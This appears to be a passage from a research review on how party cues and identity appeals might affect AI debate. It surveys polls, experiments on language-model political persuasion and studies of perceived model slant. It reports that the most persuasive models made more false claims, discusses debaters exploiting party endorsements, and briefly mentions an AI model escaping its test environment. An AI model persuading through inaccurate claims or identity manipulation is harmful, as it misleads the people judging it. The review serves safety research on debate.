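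Feelings about AI itself may also be dividing by party. Axios (2026) reported in May that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education, and these beliefs correlated with party preference. A judge with such beliefs brings a partisan expectation to the debate before either debater names a politician.

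Support for particular rules has changed much less. In the Maryland survey, support for banning deepfakes and support for labelling them each stayed within a few points of their 2024 levels. The party gap has therefore grown most clearly on who should be trusted with AI. These polls include no question on whether to regulate AI that was repeated from 2023 to 2026 with results by party, so they can't establish whether the gap on regulation has widened steadily.

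### When a party sends mixed signals

A party cue reports a party's position, and on AI the parties often lack one. The clearest case is federal pre-emption of state AI laws. Republican leaders twice failed to put it into must-pass bills, and Trump then ordered his advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). Vice President J.D. Vance argued that pre-emption would stop "progressive" states from controlling AI's future. But Senator Marsha Blackburn, also a Republican, led the effort to defeat an early version, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*. The Senate rejected that version by 99 votes to 1.

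Since then, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have backed a pre-emption bill in the House. The campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) objects that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Republican voters are not united behind the White House either. Dean Ball, who led the writing of the administration's AI Action Plan, told POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) that they "by and large are not buying" the case for no regulation. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that Trump's order has nevertheless made the factions easier to identify.

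In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI. Ortutay and Sanders add that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans preferred their own party on the issue, and about three in ten of each trusted neither. Many partisans apparently doubt that their party understands AI or shares their interests on it, so under Lupia and McCubbins's model they would be unlikely to follow the party's lead.

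Individual leaders can still send a strong signal. In a June 2026 poll by AIPI (2026), 83% of Republicans viewed Trump favourably and 91% of Democrats viewed him unfavourably. Funding is another cue. AI interests are spending on the 2026 campaigns, and politicians increasingly portray chatbots as partisan (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*). A judge who learns that an industry-funded group opposes licences could treat this as a warning about interests, much as Californians treated the insurers' position in 1988.

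A party that is split on an issue gives little guidance to someone who hears from all of its factions. But splits in both parties help debaters, because each side can quote a real Republican and a real Democrat who agree with it. A judge who hears only one name may mistake a faction's view for the party's. She is better protected when the parties agree, because if both parties' leaders support a rule, neither debater can make it look like the opposing party's project.

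### Experiments on AI proposals

Few experiments have attached party endorsements to AI policy, and the closest studies each depart from the usual party-cue design.

Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. They asked each person whether a Democratic or Republican candidate's position on AI would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. The candidate held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Republican-aligned voters in strongly Republican states said they were less likely to vote for a Republican who supported limiting state AI laws, while those in strongly Democratic states said they were more likely to.

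The experiment therefore measures how a policy affects support for a politician, which is the reverse of a party cue. It does suggest that party loyalty has limits, since some voters said they would penalise their own party's candidate over AI. Toscano and Stone warn readers to take such reports about future votes "with a grain of salt".

In its December poll, Demand Progress named a political leader, but only to Democrats. When the question named nobody, 57% of Democrats opposed the bill to block state laws. Two questions later, Demand Progress told them that Trump and some congressional Republicans were the bill's main backers, and 70% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it. The 13-point difference doesn't measure Trump's influence, because the first question asked for people's own view and the second asked what their leaders should do.

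*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment that told people about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates. It then asked whether governments should immediately stop and forbid the development and use of powerful AI for the time being. Among 1,477 respondents who on average liked Republicans far more than Democrats, 41% said yes. The experiment tests whether people excuse their own party's misuse of AI, and the material they were shown didn't include anyone endorsing a pause.

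Other researchers varied the message and left parties out. Battiston and colleagues showed people a fictitious politician's statement about AI and jobs. An optimistic statement lowered the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 2.6 percentage points, and a pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. People changed their views most when the statement contradicted what they already believed, so disagreement shrank. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a study of 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that a positive message about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation. In focus groups in July and August 2026, Engagious found an argument for safety rules that appealed to both conservatives and liberals (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The argument started with present harms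 such as lost jobs, moved on to an AI model that had escaped its test environment, and ended with future catastrophes.

These studies show that policy content can change opinions on AI without help from a party, but not how much a party's name would add. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes an experiment that varies both the message and its source, which could help answer this, but the abstract gives no results. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) is a registered trial that tests identity without any endorsement, by having people reflect on their economic or cultural group before they answer questions about AI policy.

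Trade policy may be the closest available comparison for AI policy, since it is also technical. Ma and Miles (2025) randomised the parties' positions on a hypothetical free trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people's own party opposed the agreement or the rival party backed it. Party positions could plausibly have a similar effect on support for AI licensing, but the size of that effect is unknown.

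The missing experiment would be simple to run honestly. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have backed the same licensing framework, so researchers could truthfully credit it to the Republican in one version and to the Democrat in another. Suppose the names shift opinion by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, as the party source did in the geoengineering study, and opinions have a standard deviation of 1.5. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group would need about

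2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5 / 0.24)² ≈ 610 people.

With two versions and judges from both parties, the total is about 2,450 people, well under half of Toscano and Stone's sample. Showing both names to voters of both parties could also help separate the effect of in-group trust from that of surprise.

### What a debater could truthfully cite today

Hawley is still the most useful name for a debater arguing for licences. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine critical of the idea, his current proposal would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to the Energy Department, for potential nationalisation, before getting permission to sell them. But debaters on both sides can find a true cue for a judge of either party.

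| Judge | Debater for the licence | Debater against the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | Hawley wants developers to need permission before release | Trump opposes slowing AI down; Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez back permits |
| Democrat | Blumenthal worked with Hawley on a licensing framework | Hawley's plan would give the decision to Trump's Energy Department |

Most of these cues fit the question only loosely. Someone can oppose a general slowdown and still support a licence, and Sanders wants something much stricter than a licence. Blumenthal's admirers can support a licence in principle without supporting nationalisation. An opponent can point out each of these mismatches while staying on the subject of licences, because correcting them means explaining what the proposals contain.

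The debater in favour could also tell a Republican judge that 64% of Republicans want a formal review before release. This appeals to the judge's party identity by citing the party's voters instead of its leaders. The figure is accurate, but a review does not necessarily lead to a licence, and support would probably change if the pollster mentioned nationalisation.

The argument about Trump's Energy Department is harder to classify. Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, and mentioning Trump alone may win them over. But the policy's effects also depend on who would issue the licences and whether those officials might favour friendly companies. The debater cannot raise that objection fully without telling the judge which party runs the department.

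## Experiments in which language models try to change political views

The most direct evidence on how a debater might persuade comes from experiments in which language models argued with people about politics. The largest of these experiments suggest that models persuade mainly by supplying information. They provide much less evidence on whether naming the reader's party or posing as a member of her group also helps.

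### Facts compared with other ways of persuading

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported three experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, December 2025). They collected 76,977 responses from about 42,000 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. The experiments covered 707 policy positions, such as lifting the limit on benefits for families with more than two children. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

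The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The others each added a strategy from research on persuasion, such as storytelling or "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. Another strategy, moral reframing, was to link the position to values the person already held. The information prompt called for facts, evidence and research findings that would be new to the reader.

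Conversations under the information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points relative to the control group, while those under the basic prompt moved it by 8.34. The table compares each strategy with the basic prompt and lists how many checkable factual claims the models made per conversation in the third experiment.

| Strategy | Gain over the basic prompt, all experiments | Gain in the third experiment | Claims per conversation in the third experiment |
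|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Any mix of the strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate-style argument | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Group norms | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |
| Basic prompt | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |

Strategies that produced more factual claims generally persuaded more, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of opinion change. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which researchers had earlier tested with human persuaders, did worse than giving the model no strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that this result applies to how these models carried out the strategies. People may find a machine less convincing than a human canvasser when it says it understands how they feel.

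Tailoring the conversation to the person added little. In the first experiment, some models received the person's initial rating and her explanation of it. In later experiments, they could also receive her age, education, ideology and the party she supported. Across all methods, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no single method added more than one point.

A model that knows a reader votes Labour could appeal to that identity, choose arguments about public services, or ignore the information. The small gain is therefore an upper limit on how much these models achieved by knowing a reader's party and other details. It doesn't measure the effect of deliberately using the party's name to persuade a reader.

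### The one strategy that appealed to a group

None of the eight prompts instructed a model to name a party or claim to belong to one. The group norms prompt came closest, instructing the model to begin by "establishing shared community membership", then describe how others in the community saw the issue, cite local support, and mention endorsements from respected figures. A model could still have brought up parties, since a party is one kind of community.

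Prompting these models to appeal to a shared community gained 0.04 points over the basic prompt, with a margin of error of about half a point either way, so on average the strategy did little or nothing. The basic prompt is an imperfect comparison, because a model told only to be persuasive may also mention what other people think.

The third experiment gives a stronger reason to doubt the strategy. Under the norms prompt, models made 12.0 factual claims per conversation, nearly eight more than under the basic prompt. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims should have raised persuasion by about 2.3 points, but it fell by 0.9 points. Debate-style conversations contained about as many claims as norms conversations, yet shifted people's views two points further.

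The most likely explanation is that the claims were about different things. The norms prompt asked for statistics about support, so many of its claims probably described who agreed with a policy, while the debate prompt encouraged cost-benefit analysis and comparisons between countries. If so, facts about what a policy does persuade people more than facts about who likes it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the prompts differed in other ways and the debate prompt also allowed appeals to public opinion and national greatness.

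A party cue might also do better than these appeals to community, because "your community" is vague and people may not care what it thinks. A committed partisan knows which party is hers and often cares a great deal about its positions. The participants had read a consent form saying they might talk with an AI, which makes a claim of shared membership hard to believe. A debate judge who knows that both debaters are AI systems would have the same reason to doubt such a claim, but she could still believe a real senator's endorsement.

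### More claims, and more false ones

The most persuasive models and prompts tended to be the least accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% under other prompts to 62% under the information prompt. An update to the same model made it 3.5 points more persuasive but lowered its share of accurate claims by about 13 percentage points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. For the open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points, added about one factual claim per conversation, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The method resembles debate training, where a predictor of human verdicts may score most of the debates.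 However, the second model could only choose among replies written under the assigned strategy, so it could not select a party cue unless the persuader had written one.

False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence whenever this would help, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A debater rewarded for persuading might make false claims as a side effect of making so many claims.

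This is partly good news for debate, because a rule that punishes false statements need not make an honest debater less convincing. But the opponent has to find the false statements. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% (nearly seven) were inaccurate. In the average condition, they made 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate. An opponent with three short turns can deal with one false claim but probably not with seven.

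Experiments on elections also suggest that models persuade people mainly through information. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin and colleagues had people talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They ran the experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. The models relied mostly on relevant facts and evidence, and became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

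These conversations can't show what a party cue adds, because participants already knew the leading candidates' parties, whatever the model said. Lin and colleagues also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure that would have legalised psychedelics. This is closer to what a debate judge would face, since voters have to decide about a policy and can't simply go by a candidate's party.

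### A chatbot that declares a party

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, varied a chatbot's party. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and wrote down their opinion. A language model condensed the opinion into one sentence, which they could correct. They then had up to four exchanges with a chatbot that spoke for either their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them.

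The chatbot's first reply stated which party's viewpoint it was taking and whether it agreed with the participant. For example, it might tell a Democrat who opposed tariffs that, from the viewpoint of many Republicans, it agreed with her. This is the closest existing test of a declared identity in a conversation with AI, because the researchers assigned the party and the opinion separately. Outside an experiment the two usually go together, so it is hard to tell whether a reader is responding to a Republican or to a conservative argument.

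The conversations changed how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than the other, which Kim and colleagues measured on a scale from 0 to 100. This gap was 5.3 points smaller among people who talked to an agreeing chatbot from the other party than among those who talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own, mainly because they felt warmer towards the other party. Among people who talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party, the gap was 3.1 points smaller than in the same comparison group, mainly because they felt cooler towards their own party. At least four weeks later, these differences had disappeared.

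People's opinions on the issue, by contrast, did not change reliably in any condition. People rated their agreement with a summary of their own view, so most presumably started well above the midpoint of the scale. A disagreeing chatbot that persuaded them would have lowered their rating, and an agreeing one would have raised it.

The figures allow the same rough calculation as in the climate experiments, where *g* is the advantage of belonging to the listener's party and *u* the advantage of arguing against one's own side. Among people who met a disagreeing chatbot, one from their own party moved them 0.66 points further towards its view than one from the other party did. That estimates *g* + *u*. Among those who met an agreeing chatbot, the one from the other party strengthened their opinion by 1.05 points more, which estimates *u* − *g*. So

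*u* = (0.66 + 1.05) / 2 ≈ 0.86 and *g* = (0.66 − 1.05) / 2 ≈ −0.20.

Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 1.2 points, so both are compatible with no effect and with a gain of nearly a point. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.4 points and would usually have missed one smaller than about 1.6. Its null result is therefore weak evidence that identity doesn't matter.

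Some exploratory results hint at effects in particular groups. On topics other than the economy, a disagreeing chatbot from the person's own party moderated opinions by 2.8 points compared with an agreeing one. The corresponding figure for a chatbot from the other party was 1.3 points, though this estimate is less certain. Among Democrats, the two figures were 2.6 and 2.3, so the chatbot's party seems to have hardly mattered compared with its disagreement. Republicans moved little in either case. On economic topics, an agreeing chatbot from the other party strengthened people's opinions by 3.6 points more than one from their own party, as we would expect when support comes from an unlikely source, but this did not happen on other topics.

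The experiment is incomplete mainly because the chatbot was not trying to win. It was instructed to be a respectful "discussion partner" and, when it disagreed, to correct the belief that members of a party all think alike. It could do that without changing anyone's mind about tariffs. A debater would mention a party in whatever way, and at whatever point, most helped its side.

The chatbot's party may also have changed its arguments. Its instructions were to hold the values typical of its party, so a Republican chatbot disagreeing with a Democrat probably gave different reasons than a Democratic chatbot would have. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of party identity with the effect of policy content. To separate the two, an experiment would have to present identical arguments under both party labels.

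A debater that poses as an unlikely messenger might also lose trust. People trusted AI less after talking with a chatbot that broke with its party's expected position than after talking with one from their own party that agreed with them. The drop was smaller after a chatbot from the other party disagreed with them, as people expected it to. Kim and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, but it suggests that surprise can make readers suspicious of the speaker as well as interested in the argument.

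### Arguing against the reader's party

A model can also evoke a party without naming it, by taking that party's positions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, first measured the political views of 43 models by asking them to vote on bills in Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer survey questions. Many models looked moderate overall because strongly liberal positions on some issues offset conservative ones on others. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

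The researchers, who have since updated the study, then randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy with a model. On average, voters moved 3.5 points towards the model's position. Almost all of this came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue one side. Those conversations moved people over 10 points further than ordinary ones did. When models had no such instruction, the researchers found no effect and could rule out any effect large enough to meet the threshold they had set beforehand for a meaningful one. The result for models told to argue one side is the relevant one here, because a debater always has a side to argue.

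Aldahoul and colleagues had planned to check whether several voter characteristics changed the effect. Familiarity with language models, news consumption and interest in politics made no difference. But people changed their views less when the model argued against their own party, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

This could mean that people recognised the other party's position and resisted it, as they might resist an explicit party cue. Or they may have known more counterarguments or had stronger opinions on those issues, in which case the party's name would have no added effect. The experiment did not randomly assign anyone's party, so it can't separate these explanations.

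The result may still be consistent with the British experiments, even though people there who initially disagreed with a position moved more than average, by 15.2 points against 9.4 for everyone. Disagreeing with a position is different from belonging to the party that opposes it. Whatever their party, someone who starts at 20 on a 0-to-100 scale has more room to move up than someone who starts at 80. A low starting point could therefore increase a person's movement while party loyalty reduces it. The earlier test of party leaders' positions on 24 issues did not find that messages were less persuasive when people learned that their leader disagreed, so any resistance may depend on the issue or on the conversation itself.

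Readers' beliefs about the speaker also matter. A warning that a model is politically biased may change how they respond to it, and covert AI accounts have claimed human identities that readers had no reason to doubt.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on identity appeals in debate would need models trying to win, an identity appeal that researchers control, and an opponent. No experiment described so far combines all three. People in the British experiments heard only one side, and much of the 10-point effect of an information-heavy conversation would probably disappear if a second model argued the opposite case equally well.

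A direct test would have two models debate a policy in front of a judge whose party is known. The researchers would pick one debater at random and vary whether its speeches contain many facts or few and whether they include an identity appeal.

| | No identity appeal | Identity appeal |
|---|---|---|
| **Few facts** | Three facts, then a restatement of the argument | Three facts, then an endorsement from the judge's party |
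| **Many facts** | Ten facts, then a restatement of the argument | Ten facts, then an endorsement from the judge's party |

Every speech would be the same length, say 300 words, with the last 40 used for either the restatement or the endorsement. The few-facts speeches would explain each fact at greater length. Without this control, an identity appeal might seem to help just because it makes a speech longer, or seem to hurt because it takes the place of an argument.

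Comparing the endorsement with the restatement tests whether an identity appeal adds anything to the same facts. But a debater with a word limit could instead use those 40 words for another fact, so a further version should end with a new fact about the policy. If the endorsement is more persuasive than a restatement but less persuasive than a new fact, training is less likely to favour party cues, at least until the debater runs out of good facts.

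Judges would rate the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the debate, and also pick a winner. The British data give an idea of how many judges this would take. In the second round of conversations in the first experiment, each prompt had about 3,200 conversations, and differences between prompts had a standard error of about 0.4 points. That implies a standard deviation of

0.4 × √(3,200 / 2) = 16 points

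once the analysis adjusts for each person's earlier rating. For an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, the number of judges with and without the appeal would each have to be

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (16 / 1)² ≈ 4,000.

One point is less than half the advantage of the information prompt and about twice that of personalisation. Other questions need very different samples.

| What the experiment should detect | Judges needed in total |
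|---|---|
| An identity appeal worth four points, similar to the party source in the geoengineering study | About 500 |
| An identity appeal worth one point | About 8,000 |
| The same one-point appeal, using only the choice of winner | About 31,000 |
| A one-point difference in the appeal's effect between debates with few and many facts | About 32,000 |

The third figure assumes that ratings after an even debate have a standard deviation of 25 points and that judges choose the side they rate higher. A one-point shift then changes only 1.6 verdicts in a hundred, which is hard to detect by counting wins. The last figure is four times the second because it applies to a comparison of two differences, each with its own error. It is also the relevant figure for testing whether more information makes party cues harmless.

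All this is feasible, since even the largest sample is smaller than the British one. Each judge could also rate four debates on different policies, so that 2,000 people would supply 8,000 ratings. But judges who see party endorsements in some debates and not in others may guess what the experiment is testing.

The first round should use fixed transcripts, so that only the last 40 words change. A second round should let the opponent respond. The opponent might name someone from the same party who supports its side, point out that the endorsement covers a different bill, or ignore the endorsement and return to the policy. Answering the endorsement takes words that the opponent could have used for its own case, so an identity appeal might help a debater even when it does not persuade the judge.

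## Studies of how users perceive the political slant of language models

A judge can get a party cue from a debater that never mentions parties. If a Republican judge believes that ChatGPT leans left and knows that it is arguing for AI licences, she has a cue before the debate begins. She can also get one from the company behind the model, whose chief executive may donate to politicians and appear in photographs with them.

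### Measured leaning and perceived slant

A model's measured leaning is the political direction of its answers on a test, while its perceived slant is the leaning users believe it has. A judge responds to the slant she perceives, even if it doesn't match the model's measured leaning on any test.

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) measured the political leaning of several models for the Washington Post by asking them political questions and checking which side's arguments they gave. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative, did so in half of its answers.

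Such figures depend heavily on the test. The Post limited answers to 30 words, which left little room for a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* repeated the test on ChatGPT and found similar results with the Post's instructions. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the Post's instructions.

A model's leaning can also change while its name stays the same, so a user's impression of it can become outdated. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares how two versions of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answered simulated users who asked about abortion. The version available in July 2026 gave a strongly liberal user much more conservative answers than the February version had, although both usually avoided taking a position.

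### Ratings of answers without names

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published the largest study of perceived slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed the answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models. Participants compared pairs of answers and judged their partisan slant, making 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

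*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an answer to one of the study's questions, whether the United States should keep the death penalty. The answer, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, supported abolition on the grounds that life is always valuable. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and participants rated it as left-leaning.

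On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in models from all eight companies and Democrats perceived one in models from seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Partisan suspicion alone therefore can't explain the ratings, since Democrats had little reason to invent a bias in their own favour.

Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* later reported ratings of models released up to late summer 2025. By then, participants rated Grok the most left-leaning major model, despite Musk's frequent complaints about "woke" AI. The table shows the 2025 ratings next to the results of the Post's test.

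| Maker | Users' ratings of unnamed answers, 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most left-leaning in the results published in May | 80% |
| xAI | Second most left-leaning in May, most left-leaning by late summer | 40% |
| DeepSeek | Close to neutral in May | 70% |
| Google | Close to neutral in both sets of results | 7% |

The ratings match the test results for Google but not for DeepSeek. The Post tested newer models and forced them to be brief, which could explain the difference. Readers also may not always notice when an answer gives only one side. The Post's test updates the questions Westwood's team asked, but it counts arguments, which can't replace asking users what they perceive.

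Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to be neutral. The models then used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. Participants saw less bias in these answers, particularly if they were Republicans, and were more likely to trust them. Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant highest for quality, even above answers that leaned towards their own party. This suggests that agreeing with a reader's politics is not the best way to impress her. But people may call an answer balanced because they agree with it, which would make their preference for balance look stronger than it is.

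A debater cannot follow an instruction to be neutral, because its job is to argue one side. Its text will usually lean the same way as its assigned position, and a judge who doesn't know the model's name can infer its slant only from that text. Researchers have to reveal the name to measure its effect on the slant the judge perceives.

### How neutrality became a party issue

American politicians have given voters several reasons to associate a model's name with a party. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

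Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. This exception seems to cover a model that argues one side of a debate because a user told it to.

The White House budget office explained how agencies should check compliance in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

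- a policy on acceptable use
- a document describing the model, its training data or the system around it
- guides for users
- a way for users to report biased answers.

An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. The memo names no standard test or passing score, so two vendors could both comply without anyone comparing their models. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

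Pressure then spread beyond government purchases in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, asked for comments on a proposed policy about AI companies that distort answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. The FTC suggested that these companies may be deceiving their customers. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that the policy could apply to companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular groups.

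Democrats have different complaints. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that prominent Democrats have warned about models repeating the racial and gender biases in their training data, and that left-wing organisers have urged people to quit ChatGPT. Some Democrats also feared that Trump's order would tilt models to the right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* accepts that chatbots have tended to be liberal, but warns that pressure to make them more conservative would also damage trust.

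OpenAI and Anthropic responded by publishing studies of their own models' political balance in 2025. Hall objects that both companies used their own models as graders, and that such grades often differ from how Americans rate the same answers. xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model, as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. In nine in ten biographies of Republicans and about half of those of Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it.

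The companies' reputations now differ by party, though not always as their models' answers would suggest. In a Harris poll reported by Axios in May 2026, OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a one-point gap in 2024, although Republicans had rated its models' answers as strongly left-leaning. Anthropic's gap was one point, despite its public dispute with the Trump administration. A reputation score covers more than politics, so a judge who admires OpenAI as a business might still distrust ChatGPT's answers about taxes.

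Grok is the clearest example of a model whose name and text give people different impressions of its politics. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, covers about 1.67 million requests for fact-checks on the social network X between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of a rival chatbot, Perplexity. In the same year, readers who didn't know which model they were rating placed Grok on the left. Republicans who chose Grok were probably responding more to Musk's reputation than to its answers.

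### Warning people that a model is biased against them

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested how a model's political reputation affects its ability to persuade. Between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1. Each participant held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. The model argued for the economists' view over three rounds, under instructions to be persuasive without making up evidence.

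Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One saw only a waiting screen. Another read that AI systems may have biases despite efforts to remove them. A third read a mild warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party, which might bias it against their views. The last group read a similar warning with details about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

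The details about Altman were true in both versions. Republicans learned that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticised their party. Someone could therefore use only true facts to tie the same company to either party, depending on the audience, much as a debater can choose which senator to mention.

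| What participants read | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken view, on a 0–4 scale | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | None, by definition |
| General note about bias | Not reliably different from reading nothing | None detected |
| Light warning about the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| Strong warning about the other party | 0.86 | 28% |

ChatGPT still persuaded people who had read a warning, but less than people who hadn't. The share who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% with no warning to 22.1% with the strong warning. The strong warning's effect could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 40%, and the light one's from 9% to 35%. Because these ranges overlap so much, the experiment can't show that the details about Altman added anything to a few sentences about training data.

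People who read the strong warning wrote more than the control group and argued back more, and they were no more dismissive, according to a second model that compared pairs of transcripts. They seem to have behaved more like Cohen's students, who read carefully and then found reasons to agree with their party, than like people who use a party label to save effort. A judge's long, thoughtful questions to a debater would therefore be poor evidence that she has ignored its reputation.

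The loss was no larger among strong partisans, people who disliked the other party more, or people who knew less about the topic. It also persisted whether or not the participant's mistaken view matched their party's usual position. The warning therefore seems to have made the chatbot less persuasive even when it argued against its supposed side, as when a supposedly left-wing chatbot tells a Republican that rent control doesn't work. Such an argument ought to be more convincing because it is unexpected, and these comparisons could have missed a modest effect of that kind because they split the sample into smaller groups.

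The experiment can't separate group loyalty from a reasonable concern about evidence. The warnings linked ChatGPT to the other party, but they also told participants that its answers might be biased against their views, which would give even someone with no party a good reason to check its claims. The general note is an imperfect comparison because it also reassured readers that companies try to reduce bias. A cleaner test would report Altman's donations without mentioning biased answers.

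Even without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say ChatGPT was biased against their party. The control group's responses therefore reflect ChatGPT's existing reputation. ChatGPT's losses could be larger than 28% when compared with a source everyone considers neutral. The results come from one model and one short conversation, so they don't show whether the effect would last over weeks of use.

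### A model on the reader's side

The experiment shows that a model is less persuasive when people think it sides with their opponents. It did not test whether a model is more persuasive when people think it sides with them, because none of the four groups read that ChatGPT favoured their own party. Suppose a model shifts a judge's opinion by 1.2 points when she has no view of its politics. If she thinks it sides with her opponents, the shift may fall to 0.9. If she thinks it sides with her, the shift might rise to 1.5 or stay at 1.2. If it stays at 1.2, a debater has reason to avoid seeming to side with her opponents but little reason to pretend to share her politics.

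He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, come closer to testing for a gain. They built a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot, both from GPT-5.1, by giving each a political perspective and letting it search only news sites from that side. In the first of two experiments, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, then checked four with each chatbot and rated them again.

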